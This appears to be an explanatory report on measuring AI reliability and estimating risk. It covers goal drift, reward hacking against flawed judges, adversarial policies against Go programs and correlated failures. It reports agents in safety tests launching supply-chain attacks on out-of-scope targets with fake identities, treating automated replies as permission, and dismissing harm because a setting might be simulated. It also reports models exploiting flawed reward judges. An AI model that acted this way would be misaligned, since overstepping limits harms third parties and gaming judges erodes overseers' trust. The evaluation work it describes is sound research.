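An agent can also get the same result every time and still break rules or misjudge its own answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore divide reliability into four parts, which they draw from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or how similar an agent's results, actions and use of resources are when it repeats a task
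- robustness, or how much of its accuracy it keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions (they leave out deliberate attacks)
- predictability, or how well its stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

They define twelve measures. To measure how consistent an agent's results are, they take the share p of successful runs on each task and average (2p − 1)² over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect score, although its pass^k is zero, so the measure is not very informative unless accuracy is reported with it.

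The safety score is

1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does)

Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that breaks a serious rule in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, which looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters.

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. It left out the remaining 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over those releases, but overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones.

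The parts improved unevenly. Most models coped well when the testers made tools fail 20% of the time, which supports the view that agents can recover from many errors. Many still did worse when the testers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because more capable models can attempt a task in more ways. Recent models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on the general tasks they had become no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

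Agents can fail less often than they used to even if their reliability score stays flat. The robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, so a model that improves by the same proportion in both gets the same score as before. The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. But the finding that accuracy and consistency can improve at different rates does not depend on the weights, and it means a buyer can't infer one from the other.

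### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can also start a long run with the right goal and depart from it as its context, the text it has read and written during the run, grows longer. Researchers call this goal drift. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong goal during training.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured goal drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. They simulated an agent managing an investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, while news and messages from interested parties push it towards the other goal. All the agents tended to drift more under such pressure and when they had to adapt over long periods. The experiments suggested that one cause was agents' increasing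 tendency to copy patterns in their context as it grew.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

where S is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and T is the total budget. If the agent invests everything, drift is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini, an older model from OpenAI, drifted over 30 steps. The newer models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, stayed at essentially zero.

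The newer models did much worse when they took over a run from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder variant, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimising emissions as an intermediate goal and then failed to switch to profit. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

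Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget. The agents may also have failed to work out what the new goal required. When the prompt left out the instruction about existing holdings, GPT-5-mini could no longer recover fully, so some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions.

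Obedience to the system prompt also did not predict resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, though it drifted readily in other tests. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better than Qwen. A short test of conflicting instructions is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will behave over a long run.

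Each stock-trading experiment had only ten runs per model, and all the inherited drift came from GPT-4o-mini. The effect also varied with the setting. In a second simulation, agents were told to place insured patients first in an emergency room queue, while deaths and messages from the hospital's administrators pushed them to treat the most severe cases first. An agent that resists drift in this simulation is following an objectionable instruction. Menon and colleagues note that agents which hold firmly to a goal may also be harder to correct.

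### GPT-6 Astra's attacks on out-of-scope targets

A capable agent may also keep to its goal but ignore limits on how to pursue it. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra for this at AISI before OpenAI released it (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). They gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges and specified which parts of a network it could attack. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the results of every command, so no attack could reach a real system.

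Most runs began with a summary of earlier work, like those agents write when their context fills up. The summary listed many failed attempts, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers had a model write 100 such scenarios. They set aside the 10 that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early tests and ran each of the other 90 five times, with up to 200 turns per run. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such attacks, to see what the model itself would attempt.

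In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. The model picked an open-source project outside the test, created a fake identity, and submitted malicious code to the project's maintainer. The figures count only runs that reached this last stage. Other runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, often because it could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks.

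The researchers then tested clearer instructions on the 10 scenarios they had set aside. Adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With the original wording, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after remarking that the reply was probably automated.

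The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was more likely to complete an attack in these scenarios. Completing an attack also takes skill and persistence, and GPT-6 Astra has more of both, so the rise does not measure greater willingness to break limits alone. Some of the rise may also come from the simulation, because GPT-6 Astra remarked more often than the earlier models that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes gave this as a reason to proceed.

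A model's stated suspicion that it is in a simulation does not reliably excuse bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that the model they tested sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI test. In simulated replays, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model suspects the situation is simulated.

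The 29.2% rate comes from situations the researchers designed to bring out this behaviour, and other tests give very different rates. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of a different set of AISI cyber tests, counting any prohibited or out-of-scope action as cheating. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from one chosen point, the model began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A replay that starts just before a likely failure naturally gives a higher rate than one that starts with an ordinary task.

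The frequency of completed attacks in deployment would be roughly

share of runs that reach such a situation × chance of an attack there × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

AISI's test estimates only the middle term. The first term is probably small for most users, who do not ask for attacks on networks, but larger for security firms that leave agents running unsupervised. The third term depends on the classifiers that AISI switched off and on limits to what the agent can access. A low rate in testing would need the same caution. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

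## Turning a failure rate into a judgement of risk

A failure rate becomes an estimate of harm only when we combine it with how often people use the system and how much damage each failure does. Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. According to *Safety*, rough categories such as "very unlikely" and "severe" are often enough to decide which hazards to deal with first. With actual numbers, the calculation is

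expected harm = uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure × share of failures that nobody catches or reverses

### What one failure in a million amounts to

Suppose that people use a language model a billion times a day and it fails once in every million uses, or 1,000 times a day. The daily harm depends on what each failure does:

| Harm from each failure | Daily harm without safeguards | Daily harm if safeguards stop 99% of failures |
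|---|---|---|
| A wasted minute | about 17 hours of people's time | about 10 minutes |
| A loss of $10,000 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| A 1% chance of a death | 10 deaths | one death every ten days |

The failure rate is the same in every row. Hardly anyone would object to the wasted minutes, but most people would find the deaths unacceptable even with the safeguards, which would still leave about 37 deaths a year.

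These figures are averages, and the number of failures varies from day to day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with the same failure rate and a million uses a day, which produces one harmful output a day on average. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63% on any given day and more than 99.99% over ten days. An average also treats a thousand small losses as equal to one loss a thousand times as large. That is reasonable for wasted minutes, but not for irreversible harm or failures that an attacker can cause at will.

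A single failure rate can also hide large differences between kinds of use. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, add up the failure rates p under different conditions, weighting each by how often the condition occurs, w:

total failure rate ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's conversations are routine, and it fails in one in ten million of them. The other 0.1% concern medical emergencies, and it fails in one in a thousand of those. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 in a million, but 91% of the failures happen in medical emergencies, where they probably do the most harm. A developer who tested only routine conversations would underestimate the overall failure rate by a factor of eleven.

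### How many clean tests a claim needs

The calculation requires a failure rate, and very low rates are hard to measure. A tester who sees no failures in N independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because (1 − 3/N)^N is about 0.05. FAR.AI's limit of 0.3% after 1,000 unsuccessful random attacks follows this rule. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

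A system may have to be much better than the requirement to pass such a test reliably. One that fails once in ten million uses is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once in 58 million uses.

Language models can answer many prompts in parallel, so a large developer can run millions of trials, but a person or an automated judge must then identify the failures. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 3 million harmless answers produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. A judge may also miss failures. FAR.AI's automated evaluators missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks, and that miss rate would raise the number of clean trials needed from 3 million to about 3.9 million. The trials must also resemble actual use, or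 the bound will apply to the wrong failure rate.

Testing is infeasible for the most demanding reliability requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

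Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they fixed its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement. But the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. Combining several separately written programs does not solve the problem either, because the calculated benefit depends on how often the programs fail together, and testers would need just as long to measure that.

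The argument is weaker for systems that make few decisions. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it in about 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's formula. A model that makes a few high-stakes decisions may therefore be easier to test than one that constantly adjusts an aircraft's controls, if testers can reproduce those decisions realistically and judge them quickly.

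Butler and Finelli saw two options for life-critical software: lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. A program may still meet the one-in-a-billion requirement even if no one can show by testing that it does.

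### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Developers may be able to estimate how often rare failures will occur by extrapolating from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals so far may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the difference matters once users send many similar queries.

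Jones and colleagues studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They found that if the worst of n queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−a, the exponent a tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

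They tried the method on several Claude models, using generated queries meant to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. However, the method's average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

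Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked whether they contained a key word. The average error in that experiment was only about a factor of 1.5.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from a model's refusals break that assumption, and so do users who find new uses for the model.

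Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling a model directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each harmful answer. If 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, the estimate for the original model is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 responses, on average, to produce one harmful answer.

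On five small open models, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one question put to Microsoft's Phi-4, were far too low to check this way. The technique also requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

Harmless-looking changes of wording greatly changed the estimates. Phi-4's chance of answering a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million in the original wording, but 19% in the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. Testers who measured only the original question would have underestimated the risk for that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

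Conversations with users offer a more realistic sample than test questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the same graders examined real replies, so the researchers could compare predicted and actual rates.

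Predictions for three releases were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories with changes that large, but in only 3 of the other 9. Simulations are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the previous one, which is when developers most need a warning.

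The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. At a billion replies a day, that would mean 352,000 cases rather than the predicted 17,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Those differences may be fixable, but detection is a harder limit, because they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies, 30 times as often as one in a million.

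### Driverless cars and evidence from use

Developers of driverless cars can compare the cars' failure rate with that of human drivers. In the United States, there is roughly one road death for every 100 million miles of driving. By the 3/N rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this.

*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover the necessary distance, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. It concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.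 Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. By the 3/N rule, 10 million miles without a death would show only that the cars' death rate was less than about 30 times the human rate.

Showing that driverless cars are better takes longer than showing that they are no worse. If they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, a fleet would need to drive more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. If injury crashes are 100 times as common as fatal ones, a fleet needs about a hundredth of the miles to show the same percentage improvement.

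Comparisons based on these more common crashes also have weaknesses. People do not report every minor crash, so official figures can make human drivers look safer than they are. A driverless taxi service may operate only in certain cities or avoid bad weather, so a fair comparison uses the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads and in similar conditions. Fewer minor crashes may not mean fewer deaths, because different mistakes may cause minor and fatal crashes. Developers also update the software, so miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

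The case for using imperfect self-driving cars anyway rests on expected harm. Suppose a country has 30,000 road deaths a year and a tenth of its driving switches to self-driving cars that cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. Those cars would kill 2,400 people a year, but human drivers would have killed 3,000 over the same distance. Kalra argues that widespread deployment is the true test of safety, and warns that overly strict standards might prevent it from ever happening. But nobody knows at the start whether the cars are safer. If they caused 20% more deaths per mile instead, the same switch would cause 600 more deaths a year.

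Developers can limit this danger by keeping exposure low while they gather evidence. *Safety* describes how developers of self-driving cars test first in simulation, then on closed tracks, then on public roads with a human driver ready to take over. A car with three times the human death rate would cause only 0.3 deaths on average over its first 10 million miles. A language model can reach millions of users within days of release, so unless its developer restricts access, use can grow much faster than people can investigate failures.

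### Who sets the acceptable rate

Measuring a failure rate doesn't determine how much risk people should accept. Levy and Perl compare that decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel. After years of deliberation, aviation experts set a limit of one in a billion per hour on the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails.

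Aircraft makers calculate the probability of physical faults, such as a broken circuit, and rely on a strict development process to keep design errors out of the software, rather than demonstrating this figure by testing software until it fails. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. The paper adds that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

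Levy and Perl say that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software followed an unsafe design, repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings.

Applying aviation's failure rate to an AI system would not give it aviation's level of safety, because the number of uses may be very different. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a function that fails once in a billion hours will fail about once every 20 years. A language model that fails once in a billion uses will fail about once a day if people use it a billion times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does.

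Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act does not set numerical thresholds. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) points out that a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is responsible for the tool's compliance but may lack the technical information to demonstrate it.

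The high-risk requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

One proposal would have each company declare its own threshold. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, suggest requiring a system to pass at least this share of robustness tests:

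threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated decline)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or an official standard. If a company claims a 97% pass rate for its system and tolerates a decline of two points, and the floor is 90%, the threshold is 95%. The company must record the source of each number so that an assessor can challenge it.

A company could lower its threshold by claiming less, so the rule's strictness depends on its floor. The number and choice of tests also matter. Paul and Nandy ran 200 attacks on a financial advice chatbot, and 8% elicited advice it was supposed to withhold, which was enough to show that the chatbot fell short of its threshold. But if all 200 attacks had failed, the 3/N rule would have shown only that fewer than 1.5% of similar attacks succeed, which is far too weak for failures that could do serious harm.

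Levy and Perl would instead have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then certify whether a system meets that rate. Their test feeds a classifier randomly altered versions of an input and records the highest score it gives to any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, the test uses the curve to estimate how often the classifier would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during testing. A second step averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

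This separates the value judgement from the measurement and lets people affected by the system contest the number. But the test may not be precise enough for the numbers an authority would want. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%, apparently meaning one percentage point. An error of one percentage point would be 10 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

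Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured result. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires more than 2 × 10^18 samples, which would take over 70,000 years at a million samples a second. The test is more practical for failure rates of a few per cent. It also covers only random changes, so a certificate would not establish robustness to deliberate attacks.

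A certificate can also become outdated while the model stays the same. The financial advice chatbot answered questions from a library of documents that its operators rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody reassessed it. Paul and Nandy argue that such a change does not clearly count as the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment under the Act. They would require a new check whenever the documents change. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change in how people use the system.

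## When a very small failure rate is still too high

The expected-harm calculation works best when failures happen by chance, do limited harm and come one at a time. A rate of one in a million then produces a fairly predictable loss that people can weigh against the benefits. Those who argue that some systems need near-perfect robustness point to cases where these conditions do not hold. Something may be searching for flaws, a single failure may be irreversible, or thousands of copies may fail at once. They add that each failure does more harm as systems become more capable.

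### Training against a flawed judge

Developers often use one model to train another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the main model to earn high scores from it. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that this makes the main model an attacker of the reward model. Training makes the main model more likely to give any answer that scores well, including answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. This can happen even if the main model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

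The simplest case is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets a higher score than any honest answer. The developer will select an exploit whenever the batch contains one. If the answers are independent, the chance of this is 0.01% with a single answer but 63% with 10,000. The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, so a failure rate measured on randomly chosen answers is a poor guide to how the evaluator will perform when someone selects for high scores.

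A developer can respond by choosing from fewer answers. Choosing the best of N answers makes an exploit at most N times as likely, so with 16 answers the chance stays below 0.2%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection nearly achieves the best possible trade-off between raising the reward and staying close to the original model. But that limit assumes an ideal reward model. With a flawed one, some of the extra reward may come from exploits.

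A single successful exploit is not enough for reinforcement learning to change a model's behavior. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with another language model as the only judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The original model gave such answers 19 times in 174,760 responses, or about once in 9,200. At roughly that rate, no exploit took hold in three control runs, each with 300 training steps of 256 responses.

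The researchers then made worthless answers more common by adding them to the model's earlier training data. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones, where honest answers also earned plenty of reward. They predicted which exploit would come first from its exposure:

exposure = responses per step × chance that the model gives the answer × chance that the judge accepts it

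In all 12 runs, the exploit with the highest exposure, measured in rewards per step, took hold first. The answer that the judge was most likely to accept took hold first in only 6 runs. Each exploit earned 234 to 804 rewards before taking hold, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. At the original model's exposure of less than 0.03, collecting 300 rewards would take over 10,000 steps. If the pattern holds that far outside the tested range, a tenfold cut in the failure rate would delay exploitation tenfold but would not prevent it.

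Developers can also repair the judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. A style check stopped this. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked one worthless answer in each of four runs, the model learned to exploit another in every run. A repair helps most when the judge has few other flaws the model can find.

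Training can do much more damage when the judge's errors are common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so this is an example of training amplifying a common error rather than a rare one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts. The judge's scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

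Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why a program had allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate exactly which reasons mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One judge checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient but did not penalise irrelevant ones. When trained on this judge's scores, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons. Its score from the judge reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on exact scores instead raised the true score to 0.871.

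A judge that confused closely related reasons and a language model acting as the judge both did little or no damage. The overly generous judge produced worse results than exact scoring in all ten repeat runs, though by varying amounts. These results weaken the case for requiring a perfect judge. The dangerous errors are overly generous judgments that the model triggers often enough to learn from.

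The FAR.AI essay also rates the risk from a flawed helper as high when developers train the main model directly on the helper's score, but low to medium when the main model imitates human examples or when the helper only inspects a finished model. Even inspection can become training if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

### Go programs that stayed beatable

An attacker can be much weaker overall than the system it defeats. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. This attacker used less than 14% as much training computation as KataGo and won 97% of their games, yet human amateurs can beat it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the group is about to be captured. One of the researchers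 learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

Longer searches did not stop the attack. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 positions before each move, but a version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own training on positions from known attacks, and another was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

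| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two of these attackers needed about 5–6% as much training computation as the programs they beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily recognise once they have seen one. The attack on the first defence was new, and led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

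The defences did make attacks harder. The best new attacker won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move. The attacker in the table's second row won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training did not help. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

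Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because the rules allow few moves, the aim is unambiguous, and playing well against an opponent is the whole task. A reward model must judge almost any text. On the other hand, the attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked during training and play. Someone attacking a commercial model may face usage limits, but a model in training receives scores from its reward model at every step.

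### Failures that nobody can undo

Retraining can correct a failure only if people survive it and notice it in time. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. Only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

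Distribution shift causes limited damage in such a setting. The system may behave badly when conditions change, but developers train it on the new cases and it adapts before the losses become large. Christiano's target is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what its developers want, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose a decision can cost at most $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million decisions is $1 million, or $1 per decision. For 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If a single decision could cost $10 billion, the limit for a million decisions would exceed the world's annual economic output and guarantee nothing useful.

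Christiano does not prove that neural networks meet this target. Standard proofs cover simpler learning problems with convex losses, where every downhill path leads towards the best solution. He expects networks to behave similarly. His argument also assumes that developers can measure what they want from each decision, the part of the problem he hopes to isolate. He adds that low stakes are not always safe, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people do not understand.

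In a high-stakes setting, a single failure may be impossible to recover from. Keeping the total risk of disaster below 1% over a million decisions would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million, and developers could not reach that rate by learning from disasters as they happened. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes a harder case, in which ten clever people check the plans of an AI system with harmful goals. The system is likely to find a harmful plan that they miss, so the average failure rate on ordinary plans would be a poor guide to the risk.

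A system may need near-perfect robustness against only a few kinds of failure. The FAR.AI essay gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on road signs, and minus 10 for crashing. An attacker could exploit this flaw to waste the passengers' time, but the reward model is robust where it matters most because the attacker could not make a crash score well.

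This approach requires developers to know which errors are catastrophic. That is easier for crashes than for advice or computer code with delayed effects. Developers may be unable to meet even the narrower requirement. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* notes that an acceptable worst case is always harder to achieve than an acceptable average, and is typically impossible in machine learning. If that is right, a developer who cannot make a high-stakes decision reversible has a strong reason not to give it to a learned system.

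### Copies that fail together

Dividing a large decision into many small ones reduces the risk only if the errors don't coincide. Suppose five models vote on whether a plan is safe, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes, but if the models are identical copies that always make the same errors, it is wrong once in 100.

The same problem affects systems that don't use voting. Imagine 1,000 power stations run by software that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one station fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days. If every station runs the same software and the same input triggers the fault everywhere, all 1,000 fail together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a grid that can cope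 with losing one station may collapse if it loses them all.

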